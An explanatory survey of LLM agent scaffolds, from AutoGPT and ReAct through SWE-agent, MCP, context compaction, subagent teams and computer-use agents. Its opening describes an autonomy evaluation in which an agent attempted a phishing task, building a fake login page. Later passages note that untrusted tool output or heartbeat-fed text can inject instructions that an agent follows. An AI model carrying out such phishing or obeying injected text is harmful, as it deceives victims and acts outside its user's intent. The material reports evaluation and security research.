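Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, and the best agent completed four tasks. In the phishing run, errors accumulated over more than a hundred actions. The agent delegated the research on the student without mentioning that the student was at Harvard, so the subagent researched someone else with the same name, and the main agent put that person's details into its email. It wrote a fake login page from a summary of the real one, so the copy was unconvincing, and it ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web host's site.

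Loops like this ended more than half of one agent's failed tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also saw agents invent names and email addresses, and blame valid credentials for a bug in their own code. The agents did recover from some mistakes, especially when they got an informative error message. To make runs reproducible, the testers always took the most probable next token. This may have contributed to the loops, because it left no randomness to break a repeated pattern.

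With one run per agent and task, the study is too small to rank the agents precisely, but it gives an early hint that post-training might improve agents even when it isn't meant to make them autonomous. GPT-4 as released, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version in nearly the same scaffold. However, the pre-release version also had a much smaller context window. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that all four agents were far from replicating on their own, and warned that better scaffolds, fine-tuning or larger models could change this.

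### Reflexion and Voyager

Two research projects from the same year gave agents better evidence about their mistakes. *Reflexion* (2023), by Noah Shinn and colleagues, lets an agent attempt a task several times. After each failure, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. If an agent in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, keeps searching the wrong cupboard, the model might write that it should start with the worktop next time. The model's weights don't change, so the agent learns only through the text added to its prompt.

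Reflexion beat strong baselines on ALFWorld by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds of learning. It gained 20% on HotpotQA's multi-step questions and up to 11% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The method assumes that the environment returns a score, or at least reports success or failure, and that the agent can start again. Games and programming exercises meet both conditions, but someone who asks AutoGPT for a marketing campaign can't judge the result or start again until the campaign is over. Developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version that wraps a ReAct agent, checks it after every action and keeps only the three latest reflections.

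*Voyager* (2023), by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Like BabyAGI, the agent sets its own tasks, but it chooses them to encourage exploration, and it acts by writing small programs. The scaffold runs each program and returns any error messages and the resulting game state to the model, which revises the program and checks whether the task is complete. The scaffold saves successful programs in a library for later programs to call, which allows the reuse that Xiao found missing in AutoGPT. An agent that has learned to make a wooden pickaxe, for example, doesn't have to work it out again.

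Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier methods, travelled 2.3 times as far and reached key stages of the game's technology tree up to 15.3 times faster. It could also use its skill library in a new Minecraft world. However, its feedback was unusually good, because a program can read the state of a game exactly and immediately, which is rarely possible when an agent is running a business or managing an inbox.

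### OpenClaw and the always-on agents of 2026

Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, and AutoGPT became a platform for building agents. Their design returned in personal agents that run continuously on a user's machine. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. Users send it requests through messaging apps.

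*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) divides OpenClaw into a local memory, an autonomous loop, a gateway that selects the model, and add-on skills from its users. AutoGPT has counterparts to most of these components.

| | AutoGPT in 2023 | OpenClaw in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Name, role and goals at the start of the prompt | Text files about the agent and its user |
| Memory | Files, and a search by embedding | Text files, and a search by embedding and keyword |
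| Running alone | Continuous mode | Turns that a timer starts |
| Human approval | Before every command by default | Before high-risk commands |

OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2026) tells the agent to begin every session by reading the files about itself and its user. Long-term facts go into one memory file and running notes into a separate file for each day. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), shortly before compaction replaces old text with a summary, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down anything worth keeping. AutoGPT's prompt also advised saving to files, but left the timing to the model.

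The larger change is in how the agent runs unattended. BabyAGI always had to find another task. OpenClaw has a heartbeat, a timer that periodically starts a turn in which the agent checks a list of standing tasks and may call tools. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) explains that if nothing needs attention, the agent outputs a fixed code and the scaffold shows the user nothing. If the list is empty, the scaffold doesn't call the model. The agent can therefore do nothing when no task needs attention, which removes one cause of the endless and expensive runs of 2023. The same paper points out a new risk. The heartbeat shares a session with the user's conversation, so outside text that the user never saw can enter the agent's context.

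The models have changed more than this design, because developers now train them on whole tasks with tools. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), which looks back at the excitement over BabyAGI and AutoGPT, credits reinforcement learning with making later agentic models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 possible. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that install the tools they need and fix bugs they encounter, whereas the agents of 2023 often repeated a failing command. This is a research group's account of its own agents rather than a controlled comparison, and some of the improvement may come from OpenClaw's better scaffold.

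Memory has improved less. In the experiments for *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw's memory between sessions was still "fairly unreliable", even with the daily notes and the prompt to save them.

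## Tool calls and interfaces designed for models

The agents of 2023 could act only when a scaffold successfully parsed a command from the model's text. Developers have since made this step more reliable by training models to write valid tool calls and by redesigning the tools to suit models.

### Commands in free text

ReAct's scaffold looks for a line such as "Search[High Plains]" and splits it into an action name and an argument. If the model omits a bracket or writes "I will search for High Plains", a person would understand the output, but the scaffold has nothing to execute. A more lenient parser might execute a command that the model had mentioned only as a possibility.

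Scaffolds usually respond to a bad command with an error message. SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, prompts the model to try again until it gives a valid reply, then removes all but the first error message from the context. Each retry requires another model call, so it helps to use a model that gets the format right.

### Toolformer

WebGPT learned its browser commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) needed only a handful of examples per tool, because the model produced its own training data. The paper used GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion weights, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering model.

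GPT-J first inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text, and a program executed them. The program then kept a call only if its result made the next few words easier to predict:

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the model's loss on the following text given the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. The loss is log-perplexity over the next five tokens, with the nearest weighted most heavily. In a sentence about the Nile, for example, a call that returned the river's length reduced the loss by 2.08, making the following tokens about eight times as likely (e^2.08 ≈ 8). Finally, Schick and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls.

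When the trained model outputs the arrow that comes before a result, the program pauses generation, runs the call and inserts the real result, much as ReAct's scaffold does at its stop string. The table gives percentages of correct answers. The third column shows the trained model's scores when the program prevented it from making calls.

| Task | GPT-J | Toolformer without calls | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion weights) |
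|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| General questions (WebQuestions) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |

These gains came partly from training and partly from a rule for when to start a call. The program started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if it didn't rank first. Without this rule, the model made calls on only 8.5% of WebQuestions and scored 19.3%, barely more than with calls blocked.

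Toolformer could make only one call per input. Its training data contained no sequences of calls, so it never learned to use one tool's output as input to another or to refine a failed search. ReAct could do both without additional training, but it needed a much larger model and examples in the prompt.

### Function calling and the Model Context Protocol

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI added function calling to its interface for developers. A developer describes each available function in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields that structured data must contain and the values they can take. A description of a weather function might look like this:

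```
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather in a city",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The developer's program sends this description along with the user's question. If the user asks about the weather in Boston, the model outputs the function's name and the arguments {"location": "Boston", "unit": "celsius"}. The program runs the function and returns the result to the model as a separate message. In *OpenAI*, a blog post from the same day, the programmer Simon Willison described this as effectively an implementation of ReAct.

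Function calling was partly a trained ability. AutoGPT had already asked GPT-4 for replies in a fixed format using only a prompt. According to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect when a request needs a function and to write arguments that match the function's description. A month later, OpenAI reported a "significant improvement on calling functions" in the new GPT-4. It published no error rates, so how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the clearer format is unknown.

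The program that runs the model can also enforce the format by setting to zero the probability of any token that would break the schema. Every call is then well formed, though it may still contain wrong values, such as the wrong city.

With function calling, developers still had to write the code connecting each tool to each scaffold. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, made these connections interchangeable. A tool's provider runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools with their schemas and executes calls to them. The scaffold fetches the list, shows it to the model and passes the model's calls to the server. Connecting 5 scaffolds to 20 services separately would take 100 connectors, but with MCP it takes 5 clients and 20 servers. OpenAI pointed out in 2023 that text returned by an untrusted tool can contain instructions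 that the model then follows, and easier connections increase this risk.

### SWE-agent's commands

A well-formed call doesn't help much if the tool is hard to use. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are a new kind of software user and need their own interfaces. A person can ignore irrelevant lines on a screen, but a model has to process every token, and irrelevant text can make its output worse. They called their design an agent-computer interface and built it on top of a shell, the Linux command line.

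Three search commands find file names, or text within a file or folder. If a search has more than 50 results, the scaffold shows none of them and suggests a narrower query. Another command opens a file in a window of 100 numbered lines, which the model can scroll or move to a given line. The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. In a plain shell, the model must rewrite the whole file or use a substitution command that is awkward for changes to several lines, and neither method shows what changed. A linter checks the code for errors after each edit. If an edit introduces a serious error, such as a missing bracket, the scaffold discards the edit and shows the model what went wrong.

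Yang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug fixes from the original SWE-bench. With a demonstration in the prompt, SWE-agent solved 18%, and the same model with only a shell solved 11%. Without a demonstration, the gap was 9 points. The 10.7-point gain they report compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to the shell agent without one.

They also changed one part of the interface at a time.

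| Version of SWE-agent | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete interface | 18.0% | – |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| Window of 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Whole file shown | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% | −3.0 |
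| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |

With 300 problems, the standard error of an 18% score is about 2.2 points. The smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, but the edit command clearly mattered. Showing search results one at a time, as editors for people do, was worse than having no search commands, because the model went through every match until it ran out of money or context.

Editing remained difficult even with the linter. On the full benchmark, just over half of the runs included at least one rejected edit. A model about to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually making the edit successfully, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one rejection.

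### A fixed pipeline and a bare shell

Agentless, a system published two months after SWE-agent, removed the free loop. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, argued that models of the time were easily confused when they had to choose their own next step, and that one bad step could spoil all the later ones. Their program therefore fixes the order of the work and calls the model only for separate subtasks:

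1. The model sees the project's file names and the problem report, and picks suspicious files. A search by embedding suggests more.
2. It sees an outline of the top three files, chooses relevant classes and functions, then reads those to choose where to edit. The program samples four sets of locations.
3. It writes ten possible repairs for each set, 40 in all.
4. It writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs these and the project's existing tests on the repairs, discards the weaker ones and submits the most common of the rest.

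With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per problem. This was the best result of any open-source system, though several commercial ones did better, up to 43%. SWE-agent solved 18% to 23%, depending on the model, at $1.62 to $2.53 per problem. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the loop, since Agentless also chose among 40 repairs while SWE-agent submitted one. The tests Agentless generated were also an imperfect guide to whether a repair was correct. For 213 problems it produced tests that seemed to reproduce the bug, but only 94 of them passed when run on the correct human repair.

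A fixed pipeline also suits only the kind of task it was built for. Agentless can repair a reported bug, but it has no step for installing a missing program or configuring a server.

As models improved, SWE-agent's own developers removed its special commands but kept the loop. The result, mini-SWE-agent, uses only the shell, and its core is about 100 lines of Python. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, found that it extracted commands from the model's ordinary text instead of using function calling. On the project page, *mini swe agent*, the developers ask what would happen if SWE-agent were 100 times smaller "and still worked nearly as well". They report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent.

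That score shows that a strong model can work well without the special commands. It doesn't show whether they would still have helped, because it comes from a much stronger model and a different set of problems.

### Dedicated tools against a shell in 2026

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested this directly by running the same models in the same loop with two sets of tools. The full set had a shell and seven dedicated tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and fetching web pages, while the other had only the shell. They used three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with model sizes in billions of weights.

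| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full set | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, full set | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128B) | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest model needed the dedicated tools because it kept calling them even when they weren't available. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. The largest model did better with the shell alone, and its cost per SWE-bench problem fell from $2.33 to $1.11. It combined several operations in one command and wrote more code at once. The median size of its largest edit grew from 18 lines to 54, and it re-edited the same file less often.

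Mistral's results show that a model's overall ability doesn't by itself determine how well it works with only a shell. With the full set of tools, it was the best of the four models on SWE-bench, but it lost 23 points when it had only the shell, and about a third of those shell-only runs ended without changing any file. On Terminal-Bench, it did better with the shell alone. Even with the full set, it used the shell for 72% of its actions there, compared with 40% on SWE-bench. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in training and earlier exposure to tools may contribute to such patterns.

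Each model attempted each task only once, and on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, only the smallest model's drop was statistically significant. The two versions also had different prompts, and the dedicated tools refused to edit files the model had not read and checked Python code after each edit. The study therefore compares whole interfaces, not just different numbers of tools. Still, the largest model improved without these safeguards, which suggests that it depended on them much less than GPT-4 Turbo depended on SWE-agent's linter.

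Fan and colleagues also removed a tool for writing and updating a plan. Without it, the smallest model's score on SWE-bench fell from 25.2% to 13.6%, mostly because the model stopped before trying a repair. The largest model's score rose slightly, from 65.8% to 67.8%, but its cost per problem rose from $2.33 to $3.31 because it repeated more checks after an edit and stopped later.

### Interfaces that fit a model's training

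Special tools for finding code have declined the most. Even in 2024, the model's choices from a list of file names in Agentless included the right files for 79% of problems, compared with 70% for embedding search. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026 and found that none searched code by embedding.

Editing tools still matter, but the best design now depends on the model. For *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold for seven families of models and analysed about 154,000 trajectories. OpenAI's models tend to edit with a command called apply_patch, which takes changes in a particular format. Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing, but better with separate tools. Showing line numbers helped most models, but Grok confused them with the file's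 text.

Prompts about tool use also affected models differently. Asking Claude for at least 50 tool calls made it test its assumptions more often, while Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached 50. Telling those two to use tools as much as possible worked better.

Gupta and colleagues attribute these preferences to training. They don't report scores with and without each adjustment, so the size of the effects is unknown. Their scaffold matched or exceeded the published score for 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. This shows that the adjusted interface works well, but it doesn't show which adjustments are necessary.

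Some interface features help every model. After each command, the scaffold returns the exit code and any error text. It shortens long output by removing the middle, because a test summary usually comes at the end. It rejects an edit if the text to be replaced appears more than once, and after a successful edit it shows exactly what changed.

Even models trained to call tools depend on correct parsing. In Gupta and colleagues' first tests, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved 42% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 62% OpenAI had reported. The model uses reserved tokens to separate its reasoning from its tool calls, and it sometimes misplaced one. The server then included the stray token in the tool's name, so the scaffold rejected the call. In one run, the stray token was not visible to the model, which treated the error as its own mistake and stopped trying to read the file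 it needed. Gupta and colleagues changed the server to report such output as an error, so that the scaffold could discard it and sample again. The score rose to 64.6% with the same weights and tools.

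## Memory, subagents and token budgets on long tasks

Models that call tools reliably can work through longer tasks, but the scaffold still resends the whole trajectory at every step, along with the instructions and tool descriptions. If the instructions and descriptions take up P tokens and each step adds d more, step k reads P + (k − 1)d tokens, and a run of n steps reads about

nP + dn(n − 1)/2

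With P = 10,000, d = 2,000 and n = 100, the total is 10.9 million tokens, of which 1 million are repeated instructions and 9.9 million are accumulated steps. The input to the hundredth step alone is 208,000 tokens, which exceeds a 200,000-token context window.

### What caching changes

Only 208,000 of the 10.9 million tokens the model reads are new, and the rest repeat text it has already read. A model's calculations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a provider can store the calculations and reuse them if the next call begins with exactly the same text.

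Caching makes long runs much cheaper. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of uncached input (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Without a cache, the input for the 100-step run would cost about $87. With one, it would cost about $10 if cached tokens were a tenth of the full price, not counting output or any charge for writing to the cache.

The number of cached tokens still grows with the square of the number of steps, and cached text fills the context window just as quickly as uncached text. If a scaffold deletes or rewrites a line near the beginning of the history, the provider can't use the cache for anything after it and has to process that text again.

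### Truncation and compaction

The simplest way to make room in the context window is truncation, which deletes the oldest text. SWE-agent shortened old results even when they still fit, and did slightly worse in tests when it kept them all in full. But truncation can also delete the plan, which is often in the oldest text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent that saves its plan to external memory at the start, because the scaffold truncates the context beyond 200,000 tokens.

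Compaction replaces old text with a summary that the model writes. If the scaffold in the example compacts the history into 2,000 tokens after every 25 steps, the model reads about 3.7 million tokens over the run, including the calls that write the summaries, instead of 10.9 million. If the summaries stay this short, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square.

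Compaction can lose important details because the model has to write the summary before it knows which ones will matter. It might record that it repaired a function but omit two attempts that had already failed, and then try them again. If it wrongly writes that a test passed, the original output is no longer in the context to correct the mistake, and later summaries build on it.

### Notes, to-do lists and retrieval

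Notes in files preserve exact wording and survive compaction, but the agent has to write down the right things, reread them at the right time and keep them current. A note that the login test fails becomes misleading as soon as someone fixes the test. The OpenClaw experiments showed that even daily notes and a reminder to save them don't guarantee a reliable memory.

A to-do list is a short note that the agent rewrites as it works, and each rewrite puts the remaining tasks back at the end of the context. The agent can still tick off a task it hasn't done. How much the list helps depends on the model. When Fan and colleagues removed the planning tool, their smallest model's score fell by almost half, while their largest model's rose slightly.

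Retrieval keeps information outside the context and inserts only what a search returns. AutoGPT searched its memories automatically and added the most similar ones, though similar text is not always useful. Current agents more often search through tool calls, so they can use each result to revise the next query. But an agent may not search for a fact if nothing left in its context points to it.

### Subagents with their own context

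A subagent is a separate model run, with its own context window, that a lead agent starts to do part of a task. If a subagent reads 50,000 tokens of search results and returns a 1,000-token report, the lead agent's context grows by only 1,000 tokens plus the request.

Anthropic's Research feature, built in 2025, uses a lead agent that plans the work and typically starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead can then start more subagents or finish, and a final agent adds citations. On Anthropic's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time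 and failed.

The 90.2% is a relative gain, and the comparison favours the team because the team uses more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens. However, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

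Delegation fails when the instructions leave out something the subagent needs. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten subagents for complex research. The lead agent still had to wait for a whole group of subagents to finish, so one slow subagent could delay the whole task.

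Subagents can also run on a cheaper model than the agent directing them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Claude Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 workers achieved 96% of the performance of Fable 5 alone on BrowseComp, at 46% of the cost.

### Several attempts and one choice

A scaffold can also run the same task several times and submit one result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

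1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of five is correct is 83%. But if the scaffold picks one of the five at random, it still submits a correct result only 30% of the time. The gain therefore depends on how well the scaffold can recognise a correct attempt. A program that checks mathematical proofs can do this almost perfectly, whereas the tests that Agentless generated to choose between repairs were often wrong. Attempts by the same model also tend to share its misunderstandings, so they are not fully independent. Triframe, a scaffold from METR, applies the same idea to individual steps by having the model rate several possible actions.

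### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combine many of these remedies in a loop much like ReAct's. At the start of a session, both load a file of standing instructions (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex) where developers can put build commands and project rules.

According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code's context fills up, it first clears old tool results and then, if necessary, summarises the conversation. Detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost, so Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md.

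Willison (2025) found by reverse engineering Claude Code that it delegates through an ordinary tool call. A subagent started this way reports only to the agent that called it. In February 2026 Anthropic added agent teams. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a team as a lead and several teammates that work in parallel and coordinate with each other. Long-lived teammates can use many tokens. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a user called rulestack reports that a single prompt ran for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived teammates used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, about 106 million each on average.

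If a user changes a setting during a session, Codex protects the prompt cache by adding a message about the change to the end of the prompt instead of editing the earlier text. When the history gets too long, Codex calls an OpenAI compaction service, which returns a shorter version. Part of the shorter version is encrypted, so users cannot check everything it preserves.

Compaction now depends partly on the model's training as well as on the scaffold. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows using compaction, and said that the model had worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours. Trained models still need instructions, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice on turns that end before the work is done and on caution that builds up.

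### Budgets of tens of millions of tokens

With a way to manage context, testers can give agents far more tokens than usual and see whether the agents use them. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports such a test, run with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private cybersecurity tasks on leading models released through November 2025. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used a compaction tool to keep more of the history available. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and took a similar approach.

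Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and older models gained less. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In UK AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, though the last doubling accounts for half the tokens.

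UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a reliable estimate requires many tasks and repeated attempts. Irregular recommends tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The cost per success is high with a small token budget, because few attempts succeed, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

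The study could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. A model could not have kept track of so much history without compaction, but newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a long run also depends on the model. The result may be specific to cybersecurity, since METR's results suggest that some software tasks do not benefit in the same way.

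A low token limit can still be useful for comparing models over time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons with only 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, and acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. In simulated attacks on company networks, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving with more.

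### From dozens of agents to a thousand

In 2025, Anthropic thought agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other in real time. By late 2026, teams of agents had translated some of the longest proofs in mathematics into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This work suits a team because agents can translate different parts at once, and Lean rejects any part that is wrong.

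| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | One researcher gave direction |
| Finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | Staff planned the work and directed the agents |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November 2026 | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | Staff supplied the statements but did not steer |

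Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the September run as largely autonomous. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the human input consisted of occasional high-level guidance. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. They could query the graph to find which pieces were ready to prove, and each piece had its own file, so they didn't overwrite each other's work.

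In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) replaced Prove2Me with general tools for the November run. Each of the 1,000 agents had a command line, a file editor and its own virtual machine, and they shared a code repository and a database. The prompt listed 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. Nobody told the agents how to organise the work, though the scaffold sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left.

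The Russian article *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes what followed. Within ten minutes, the lead had created five database tables for assigning tasks, sharing plans and notes, and tracking subtasks and finished work. It gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes the team had proved three statements, so the lead postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard and moved almost everyone to the other ten. Those ten took about 70 minutes. The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. About 750 helpers eventually split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and finished it after 28.4 hours.

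The November team used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as in September, and wrote a proof a seventh as long. These savings don't measure the value of removing Prove2Me, because the November team had a newer model and many more agents, and started with definitions and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier work. But the run shows that this model could succeed without a specialised platform. The agents still needed a way to divide and track the work, and they built one themselves in the database. They also needed people to provide infrastructure. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

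Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a project in which people played a larger part. The company's agents translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages that identifies the building blocks of all finite groups, into Lean. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), staff first divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Lead agents then broke down difficult arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote the Lean code. An agent that needed an unproved result could delegate it to another. The agents wrote code so fast that rechecking it became a bottleneck, and engineers had to build a distributed cache during the run.

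The project also exposed 34 notable problems in the published proof. The most serious was a false step in an argument from 1986. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification, about this step. The mathematicians devised a new route, and the agents proved the result it required. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Axiom later used a looser structure for the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages. The agents found many of their own tasks on that project, as a staff member explains in Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

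Large teams of agents can also write software. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that one engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and that the model coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days to produce one that starts up on a laptop. But more agents need more coordination. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test that gave 50 agents three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. They abandoned many of their early plans after zombies attacked on the first night, and four of them later spent 11 minutes choosing who would fertilise one block of wheat.

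## Agents that operate a screen, mouse and keyboard

Many programs, such as a slide editor or a company's expense portal, have no command line. A computer-use agent operates them through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person. The model receives a picture of the screen, and the scaffold turns the model's output into clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic offered this ability to developers in October 2024, when its agent solved about one in seven tasks on OSWorld, the best-known computer-use benchmark. By August 2026 the best agents had passed the human score on OSWorld.

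### One step of the loop

One OSWorld task, which Epoch AI's *OSWorld* reproduces, opens a presentation with the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The agent works in a loop like ReAct's, with a screenshot as the observation. A run might go like this:

| Step | Screenshot | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small pictures of the slides down the left side | Click at (96, 540), on the second-to-last slide |
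| 2 | That slide highlighted | Click at (96, 640) while holding Shift |
| 3 | Both slides highlighted | Right-click at (96, 640) |
| 4 | A menu that includes "Duplicate Slide" | Click at (170, 585) |
| 5 | Two new slides in the list | Press Ctrl+S |
| 6 | The saved presentation | A message to the user, with no action |

After each of the first five outputs, the scaffold performs the action, waits and takes a new screenshot. The wait was three seconds in the experiments for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced a much longer successor to the benchmark. Claude models acted through Anthropic's computer-use tool. The other models wrote short commands for pyautogui, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard.

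The model sees a series of screenshots, so it can miss whatever happens between them. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* (Jackson, 2024) gives the example of a notification that disappears before the next screenshot. Moving elements also cause trouble, as in an OSWorld 2.0 booking task where a pop-up window may have moved by the time the scaffold clicks.

Each step also takes time and adds an image to the context. Jackson cites an early user who paid about $1.30 to have Claude open and categorise one web address. Some scaffolds save steps by letting the model output several actions at once. With this option, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls in 103 steps on OSWorld 2.0, or nearly five per step. The model chooses all the actions in a batch from the same screenshot, so it can't react if the first one opens the wrong menu.

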